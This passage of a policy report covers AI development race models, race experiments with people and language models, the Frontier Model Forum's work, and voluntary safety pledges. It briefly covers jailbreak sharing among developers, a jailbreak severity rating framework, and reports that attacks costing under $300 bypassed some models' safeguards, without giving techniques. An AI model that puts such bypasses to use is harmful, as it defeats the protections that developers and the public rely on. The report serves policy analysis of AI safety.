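[1 − *F*(*x*)] · π · *x*^α / (*x*^α + (*N* − 1)*x\**^α) − *F*(*x*)

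A small step beyond *x\** raises its chance of winning at the rate α(*N* − 1)/(*N*²*x\**). This is worth having only if there is no catastrophe, so the benefit is

[1 − *F*(*x\**)] · απ(*N* − 1)/(*N*²*x\**)

The step also raises the chance of catastrophe at the rate *F*′(*x\**). A catastrophe costs the player 1, plus the π/*N* that it could otherwise expect to win, so the cost is

*F*′(*x\**) · (1 + π/*N*)

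The level can last only if the benefit is no greater than the cost. Multiplying both by *x\** and dividing them by 1 − *F*(*x\**) and by 1 + π/*N* gives Polborn's condition:

απ(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* + π)) ≤ *x\*F*′(*x\**) / (1 − *F*(*x\**))

The right side is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when players loosen their restrictions by 1 per cent. The left side measures how tempting it is to loosen them further.

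In Polborn's simplest example, *F*(*x*) rises in proportion to *x*. The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the left side, unless even the loosest possible restrictions give a lower chance. The table uses this formula with α = 1.

| Number of players | Left side, π = 0.1 | Chance of catastrophe | Left side, π = 10 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
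| 2 | 0.024 | 2.3% | 0.42 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 2.1% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 0.54 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 1.5% | 0.53 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 0.45 | 31% |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 24% |

When the prize is small, the risk is highest with two players and falls with each one added. With more players, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, but each player still loses 1 in a catastrophe.

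A large prize adds an effect in the other direction. With more players, each one's expected winnings, π/*N*, are smaller, so each has less to lose if the race ends in catastrophe. When π is 10, this effect is strong enough that the danger rises until there are four players, and only a field of more than twelve is safer than a field of two. The left side is highest when *N* is near 1 + √(1 + π), so with a prize of 100, eleven players would be the most dangerous number. Two is the most dangerous number only if π is no more than 1.

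Polborn considers this a mild restriction. Someone with a π of 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse that bet if the catastrophe were human extinction. A company may have a higher π than the people who run it, because its shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, while dominating the AI market might be worth many times that. If executives act only on their shareholders' financial interests, π could well be above 1, and the third and fourth developers would then increase the danger.

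Polborn's result also holds the players' attitudes fixed. The equilibrium depends only on the player with the highest π, and each newcomer might be more eager to win than anyone already in the race. If the field grows from two players to five and one of the three newcomers has a π of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance of catastrophe rises from 2.3 to 6.8 per cent. It would have fallen to 1.5 per cent if all three newcomers had a π of 0.1.

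Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium in this game, because a player that keeps its restrictions when everyone else has dropped theirs only lowers its own chance of winning. Polborn's comparison assumes that the players settle on the safest equilibrium, but large groups usually failed to do this in the minimum-effort experiments. A larger field might therefore have a safer equilibrium available and still be less likely to reach it.

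If α is large enough, players are completely reckless even when the prize is small. Adding players then makes no difference until there are enough of them to offset α. If a slight technical lead would decide the whole AI market, adding rivals could help too little to matter.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Some competitors prefer to release later. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release an AI system now or later. Each system might be unsafe, and the two are likely to share faults because developers use similar methods. Releasing a system now reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. A firm that waits can instead test its system privately, but the test may give the wrong result. If only one firm releases early, it wins a larger share of the market.

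Competition can then lead both firms to release too early, because each fears losing customers to the other. This is more likely when the first firm to release gains a large advantage and when the two systems are similar. Competition can also lead both firms to release too late. If private tests are unreliable and the systems are similar, a firm can learn more by watching its rival's release than by testing its own system, so each may wait for the other even when both would profit from an early release.

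As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the probability is high enough, both wait, as they should. Sometimes a firm wants to release early only because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out", and a credible promise by either firm to wait could prevent it.

The model has only two firms, so it does not show the effect of adding a third. A third firm could steal customers from the others, but it would also be another rival to learn from, so it might strengthen either mistake. The model does show that removing all competition is not enough to make releases safe. A single firm makes the socially best choice only if the harm it does not pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, equals its customers' gains divided by its profit. If it pays for a tenth of the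 harm and its customers gain as much as it does, the first ratio is 9 and the second is 1, so it has too much reason to release early.

In the restrained outcome that Fudenberg and Koh study, the trailing firm always races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle. The leader then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. A leader could therefore still pause with a rival some way behind, but only until that rival caught up. With more than two firms, at least one follower is more likely to be close, so the leader's pause would probably be shorter.

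### When accidents cost the firm its customers

If careless firms lose business, competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the model gives bad advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the supplier and the agencies can make such mistakes rarer by collecting more data for safety training.

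An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its competitors. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. As their number grows, each sells less and has less reason to invest, but the supplier invests more because its work benefits all of them. Total spending on safety first falls as agencies are added, then rises once there are many.

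This result has limited bearing on frontier developers because Tsoy varies the number of firms that use a model, rather than the number that build one, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The result applies to faults that customers notice and can blame on a particular company. If an accident would harm everyone, customers could not protect themselves by choosing a more careful supplier.

### Who competes with whom

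In the models so far, every developer competes equally with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 players who raced in pairs and tended to adopt whichever strategy was doing better. A reckless player moves faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If it moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one and the prize is within reach, then at disaster risks between 33 and 78 per cent, recklessness tends to spread even though everyone would be better off if all were careful.

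When every player competed with all the others, or with the same small number of neighbours, recklessness spread much as the theory predicted. It was much rarer when a few players had many competitors and most had very few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority.

Competition among AI developers is also uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with almost everyone, while some smaller developers serve one country or one kind of customer. A new developer might therefore have little effect on the others if it competes with only a few of them. But the simulated populations were far larger than a frontier field of five or fifteen firms, and each simulated race still had only two players.

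### People and language models playing a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people compete for money in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. An unsafe choice also immediately earned more points than a safe one, 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe rival.

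From the fifth round onwards, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the prize if they were level. A winner could then lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of its choices that had been unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if every choice was unsafe.

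The researchers found no difference in how safely people played under maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, though they had predicted safer play at 90 per cent. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict unsafe choices either. People chose unsafe development more often in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later.

The rules may explain why the higher risks deterred people so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one player makes a single unsafe choice while the other stays safe, that player wins the whole prize unless they lose everything. The chance of losing everything is only 6.7 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and 10 per cent in the group with a maximum of 90 per cent, so the player can expect 103 points in the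 first group and 99 in the second.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development after a rival's safe choice would therefore have about a 70 per cent chance after an unsafe one.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, being behind was associated with more unsafe play when both players had just played safe, but the result was barely statistically significant. It was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses of rivals' moves and race position in advance.

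Every race had two players, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger field would be more reckless. It also leaves out the shared danger, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. If players in larger groups also responded to a rival's last move, one reckless newcomer could affect several others at once. But a player with four rivals might focus less on any one of them.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran a version of the same race with three to five players, using language models in place of people. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16 per cent of the time in groups of three, 27 per cent in groups of four and 22 per cent in groups of five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate of unsafe choices rose or fell steadily as the group grew.

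This is weak evidence that group size does not matter. Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions, so Pham and colleagues do not attribute the figures to group size alone. The choice of model made a much larger difference than the number of players. In two-player races, the models' average rates over the first five rounds ranged from 17 to 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. A small model, tested separately, recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. A language model's choices may therefore be poor evidence about the incentives in the game.

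### Assumptions that change the answer

No experiment with people has yet tested how the number of developers affects an AI race, so the case for or against adding developers depends on which models' assumptions are most realistic. Two assumptions that seem to fit frontier AI well, a very large prize and partly visible capabilities, both favour the view that rivals add danger. However, in Armstrong and colleagues' harshest case and Gan's main one, most of the added danger comes from the second and third developers, and the field had reached that size by the end of 2023. A further entrant would matter most if it were unusually reckless or close enough to the leader to reduce the leader's margin.

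| Assumption | More developers add danger if | The effect weakens or reverses if |
|---|---|---|
| What developers know (Armstrong and colleagues) | Each can see how capable the others are | Each knows only its own capability, and capability counts for much more than cutting corners; risk then falls until there are three or four teams |
| What safety costs (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Polborn) | Safety uses up scarce resources that could buy speed | Restraint uses up no resources, and the prize is small |
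| Value of winning relative to the loss from catastrophe (Polborn) | Winning is worth much more; at ten times the loss, danger rises until there are four players | Winning is worth no more than the loss; two players are then the worst case |
| Attitudes of newcomers (Polborn) | A newcomer is more eager to win than anyone already racing | Newcomers are no more eager than existing developers |
| Which equilibrium developers reach (Polborn) | Larger fields fail to settle on the safest one | They settle on the safest one whatever their number |
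| How total danger grows (Gan) | It is fixed, so each laboratory counts a smaller share of it | Each laboratory adds its own; each then races less hard once there are more than three, though total risk still rises |
| Publication of findings (Gan) | Laboratories keep their findings private | All publish at once; their number then has no effect on their pace |
| Who pays for accidents (Tsoy) | Everyone suffers, whoever is at fault | The firm at fault loses money and customers, so competition rewards safety |

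## The Frontier Model Forum since 2023

Several leading AI developers have worked together through the Frontier Model Forum since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023. Most race models leave out this kind of cooperation and treat developers only as rivals. The Forum has grown from four members to six, so its history is a small real-world test of whether a larger group cooperates less.

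### Mandates and admission

The founders' joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, gave the new body four objectives: advancing safety research, identifying good practice, sharing knowledge with governments and academics, and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* omits the last objective and lists three mandates: best practices and standards, safety science, and information sharing. The Forum now works mainly on severe risks, such as the use of AI to build biological weapons or mount advanced cyberattacks.

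Applicants originally had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to joint projects. The founders defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing models, a definition that, read literally, excluded every model already on sale, including their own.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page later set more practical tests under the same three headings. On capability, a company must show it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. On safety, it must acknowledge the risks publicly, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them, support outside research, and have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release. On contribution, it must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years. The review requirement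 comes closest to requiring self-restraint, but each member runs its own reviews and decides for itself whether to delay a release.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. Both had to show that they were deploying or actively developing frontier models and that they had a record of building in safeguards. Meta made the group more varied, because its best models were open-weight while the founders mostly sold access to theirs.

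No company appears to have joined or left since. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists no later change in membership. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress in June 2026 by the Forum's executive director, names the same six companies.

### The developers outside

The Forum's membership grew by half, but the number of developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations grew faster. At the end of 2023, the Forum included two of the three such developers, OpenAI and Google. By mid-2025 it included four of twelve, because Anthropic and Meta had also crossed the threshold. Two other members, Amazon and Microsoft, were not among the twelve. The drop from two-thirds to one-third overstates how much frontier development took place outside the Forum, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone had made more than half of the models above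 the threshold.

Companies outside the Forum include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), NVIDIA, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and every Chinese developer, even Moonshot, which is close behind the leaders.

There is no public record that any of them applied or that the Forum rejected any of them, and its membership page does not name applicants. When the Forum began, Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* described Meta and xAI as left out, but xAI had just launched and had not released a model.

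Some companies outside the Forum seem to meet at least part of the safety test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes published policies from Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, South Korea's Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42. Two other outsiders, NVIDIA and xAI, signed a White House safety pledge alongside four Forum members in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

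Chinese developers probably face higher barriers. All six members are American. Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export-control law, and sharing details of a dangerous capability with a Chinese rival would raise problems under both.

### Output before and after Amazon and Meta joined

The Forum produced much more after it grew.

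| | Four members, July 2023 to May 2024 | Six members, May 2024 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs | 2 | 16 |
| Technical reports | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement to share threat information | None | Signed March 2025 |

The Forum at first published about one issue brief every five months, and later one every seven weeks. However, it spent much of the first period setting up the organization. It did not announce an executive director until October 2023, and it published its first brief the day before that announcement. It would probably have published more in later years even with only four members.

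The subjects also became more demanding. The first two briefs explained red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and how to measure training compute. Later work covered thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and outside assessments. A May 2025 brief described an emerging consensus on when a model's knowledge of biology should trigger further tests or stronger protection.

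These documents mostly describe members' practices and do not bind members to follow them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that members use or are researching, and the known limits of those safeguards. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Such policies typically set capability thresholds and call for additional safeguards when a model reaches them. But each company writes its own policy, so policies with the same structure can require different levels of caution.

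The Forum's largest financial project is the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund for independent research. The four founders and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023, before the enlargement. It opened its first round in April 2024 and awarded $4 million to 12 recipients. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The Forum began managing the fund in 2025, after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing.

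The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to measure how well a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams and regulators outside the Forum can use the test too, which makes it close to a best-shot good. The annual report lists only the four founders as the fund's company backers, so Amazon and Meta seem to benefit from research they did not pay for. However, they joined the Forum after the fund had started, and they must contribute to the Forum's own budget.

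The Forum's operating revenue rose from $2 million in 2024 to $3 million in 2025. If its six members had contributed all of it in equal shares, each would have paid about $330,000 in 2024 and $500,000 in 2025. Contributions per member therefore did not fall, but the Forum had six members for most of 2024 and all of 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of growing from four. The amounts are also tiny for these companies. In August 2026, OpenAI was taking in $3 million roughly every forty minutes.

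### Sharing information about threats

The founders promised in 2023 to create a secure way to exchange warnings. In March 2025, ten months after Amazon and Meta joined, all six members signed an agreement to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope and provide legal protection. In the meantime, the Forum arranged for researchers at other members to learn of weaknesses that Anthropic was publishing and threats that OpenAI had found.

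Under the voluntary agreement, members can share three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards. The second is threats, including the methods people use to try to steal or manipulate a model. The third is evidence that a model has gained a capability that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may use a rival's warning to improve its tests or repair a safeguard. These limits matter because a warning about a dangerous capability can also reveal how far a competitor has advanced. The brief argues that companies soon stop sharing if they fear losing a competitive advantage,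 breaking the law or being penalized by a regulator.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for making a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Members had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

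The update reports that this exchange has helped members make their models safer, but it does not give the number of warnings, name the companies that sent them or describe a specific fix. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or whether one or two supply most of the information and the rest benefit while contributing little.

In the same update, the Forum said it planned a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It repeated the aim in May but named no outside participant in its publications through July.

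### Cooperation against distillation

Competition from China gave some members a new reason to cooperate. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated despite well-known tensions between their chief executives.

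The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, published that February, addresses developers that train on a model's answers covertly or against its owner's terms. A company can legitimately distil its own large model into a smaller one, or distil someone else's under a licence that allows it. Adversarial distillation is hard to detect because each common method also has innocent uses.

The Forum's main safety argument is that a distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that the danger is greater when a developer then publishes the model's weights, because anyone can use those abilities without safeguards. The three companies also had a commercial motive, since distillation lets competitors cheaply obtain what the leaders spent heavily to develop.

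Rivals can gain from cooperating against model copying because one company's defences are of limited use alone. If Anthropic blocks a developer that is copying its model, the developer can copy OpenAI's or Google's instead. Protection against copying is therefore partly a weakest-link good, and each company benefits when the others improve their detection. Stopping followers from copying becomes more valuable as their number grows.

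The three companies are cooperating without restraining themselves, since none has to delay a model or give up sales, except to customers that break its terms. Their cooperation might make restraint easier later by lengthening their lead over Chinese projects, which Amodei treats as the limit on how far the companies can slow down. But they could also use a longer lead to keep racing.

Helping American companies detect Chinese copying could also make it harder for the Forum to cooperate with Chinese developers. They have little reason to trust a body that helps their rivals in this way, yet a pause might eventually need their agreement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the arrangement a strong first step and wanted more government oversight so that the companies could share more (FDD, 2026). Government involvement might settle the antitrust questions,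 but it would tie the Forum more closely to American policy towards China.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum released a system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four scores, which together produce a rating:

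- how much capability the jailbreak adds
- how wide a range of tasks it works on
- how easily an attacker can use it
- how easily an attacker can discover it

Without a common scale, two companies might judge the same jailbreak differently, and one company might work on a minor problem before a serious one.

The framework closely resembles a draft that Anthropic developed with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to secure software. Mitchell (2026) reported on that draft in early July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The draft had almost the same four scores and five levels of severity, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Within four months, one member's proposal had become a draft standard for the group, which is some evidence that six companies can still agree quickly on technical details.

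Anthropic's draft also shows how developers outside the Forum can affect a safety standard. It measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would receive the lowest rating today because every scanner detects it. Similarly, if a new developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a Forum member's model may add less to what attackers can do and so receive a lower rating. The same would be true of the Forum's version if it also measures capability gain this way.

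Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the framework. The announcement includes no statement from Meta, although Anthropic thanked security experts "across member companies" in its statement. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors give similar ratings. The announcement does not require members to do anything when a jailbreak receives a high rating.

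Members' safeguards also differ in strength despite shared methods. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests by the research group FAR.AI in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted attack. Attacks costing under $300 succeeded against a model from Google, a founding member, and one from xAI, which is not a member.

### What growth from four to six can show

The Forum did not become less productive when it grew, which is some evidence against the idea that any extra member damages cooperation. But this is a single case, and the two new companies joined on the same day. The Forum's staff also gained experience over these years, and more capable models gave every member stronger reasons to want warnings. Either change could have hidden a modest harm from adding members.

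The Forum also chose whom to admit. Amazon and Meta knew what they were joining, like the informed newcomers in Weber's experiments, and promised several years of support. A company can enter the AI race without making any such promise. The Forum's experience is therefore better evidence about expanding a club than about adding competitors to a market.

A more serious limitation is that the Forum asks little of its members. It has not asked them to slow down, and most of its work is the easiest kind of cooperation. Shared warnings are an inclusive good in Olson's sense, which predicts that members will welcome newcomers, and the planned pilot with non-members fits that prediction. Six companies that can share information about jailbreaks might still be unable to keep to a pause in development.

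Critics doubt that a body controlled by its members would ask for such a sacrifice. Each company has one seat on the board, and most of the directors work on policy or public affairs. Futurism called the Forum "mostly symbolic" in 2023 because no government could enforce its rules. More recent criticism concerns industry self-regulation in general. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that competitors such as Cohere have pushed back against the leading companies' proposals for regulation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) counts Nick Clegg among recent critics of self-policing. Clegg had welcomed Meta's entry into the Forum in 2024, when he was an executive there.

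The charge of self-interest applies most clearly to the work on distillation, since the companies were protecting their own products. It is a weaker criticism of the exchange of warnings, because a company that repairs a safeguard to protect itself also protects the public. But self-interest makes the members unlikely to agree to a rule that costs all of them money.

The Forum defends its narrow remit in a May 2026 brief, which argues that a short list of serious risks brings together the teams that can fix them and keeps companies willing to take part. Meserole also told Congress that the Forum has a policy against lobbying and aims to give the public and policymakers credible information. The Forum still sent five formal comments to US authorities between September 2024 and March 2026, but the policy limits its ability to campaign for laws that favour its members.

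The Forum's narrow remit also avoids the subjects on which members compete most directly, such as release dates and the pace of development, where antitrust law is a greater concern. Members have begun to discuss those subjects outside the Forum. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for frontier laboratories to act together on the pace of development, with governments helping to monitor them. A month earlier, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* had reported that these three members were planning a separate standards body.

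## Voluntary safety commitments as more companies signed

Most frontier developers have also made public safety promises, often alongside companies that do not train frontier models. Governments or industry bodies organized six large pledges between July 2023 and November 2026. The number of signers did not rise steadily. The Seoul commitments of 2024 eventually had 20 signers and the EU's code of practice had 26, but only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026.

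The table shows how many of five leading developers signed each pledge. The five (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) had the largest training runs in mid-2025.

| Pledge | Companies | Of the five leaders | Notable absentees | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, rising to 16 by July 2024 | 4 | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, rising to 20 by February 2025 | 5 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance | Anyone who reads the companies' published policies |
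| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | 17 | 0 | All foreign developers | Mainly the companies themselves |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | 26 in full and 1 in part by August 2025 | 3 in full, 1 in part | Meta, Chinese developers | The European Commission |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | 5 | Microsoft, Amazon, all foreign developers | Auditors hired by the companies |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | 2 | Google, Meta, Chinese developers | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" |

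### From seven companies to twenty

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that the commitments were not binding and applied only to future models that surpassed those already available. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* added that the companies would have tested their models anyway, and that the text did not specify the tests or who would run them.

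Eight more companies signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. Several of the new signatories, including Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, were not competing to build the most capable models.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the White House also changed which models the commitments covered. The July text covered models more powerful than any in the industry, so a company that stayed behind the leaders might never have built one. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signer's own previous best. The commitments therefore became more demanding for companies behind the leaders as more companies signed.

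At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers made a more specific promise to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a wider pledge. Its sixteen signers included xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu, and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, and to publish a safety policy before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But the signers had not agreed on a common definition of intolerable risk, as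 Tech Monitor reported, so each company could set its own.

Four more companies had joined the pledge by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They were the American companies Magic and NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax.

### Separate pledges in China and Europe

Most Chinese developers stayed out of the Seoul pledge, but in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed one of their own, organized by the country's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul pledge. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models' limits, and study the risks of frontier AI. Many of these promises resemble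 the American ones of 2023. Unlike the Seoul signers, the companies did not promise to stop development if a model proved too dangerous. Chinese law separately requires a security assessment before many chatbots can go on public sale, though the assessment focuses largely on the chatbots' output.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way for companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe to show that they have met their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to suppliers of the most capable models, who must write a safety policy, assess each model against it, report serious incidents and in most cases let outsiders evaluate the model. The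 Act allows the European Commission to fine these companies from August 2026.

By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright.

### The accord and the Paris Call

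On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the audit reports. The controls are meant to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems without their makers intending it.

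The accord is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It originally had no penalties or deadlines. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was its main drafter, according to Semafor and Politico reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg called it a start and something the whole industry could agree to. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

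Each company's duties under the accord are independent of what the others do. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the text as saying that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord is therefore closer to a set of separate promises of self-restraint than to coordination.

The government added some pressure in October, when its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the six companies agreed to deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those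 controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but this shows much less about whether a model is safe, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) listed six governments and ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, as Sakana AI no longer appeared.

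The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models they control, including during training. They also promised to support outside evaluation where appropriate, "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could plausibly keep that promise without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak, and notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

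Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both autumn pledges. Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did the reverse. The number of signers is a poor measure of how much of the frontier a pledge covers. The accord had fewer companies than the Paris Call but included all five leading developers in the table, while the Paris Call included two.

### What the White House signers did

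Of the six, only the 2023 commitments have a detailed published study of how every signer behaved. Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

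A company got a point only if a public document showed that it had done what the indicator described. A zero might therefore mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work in private. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies that signed earlier scored higher.

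| When the companies signed | Number of companies | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% | 37–83% |
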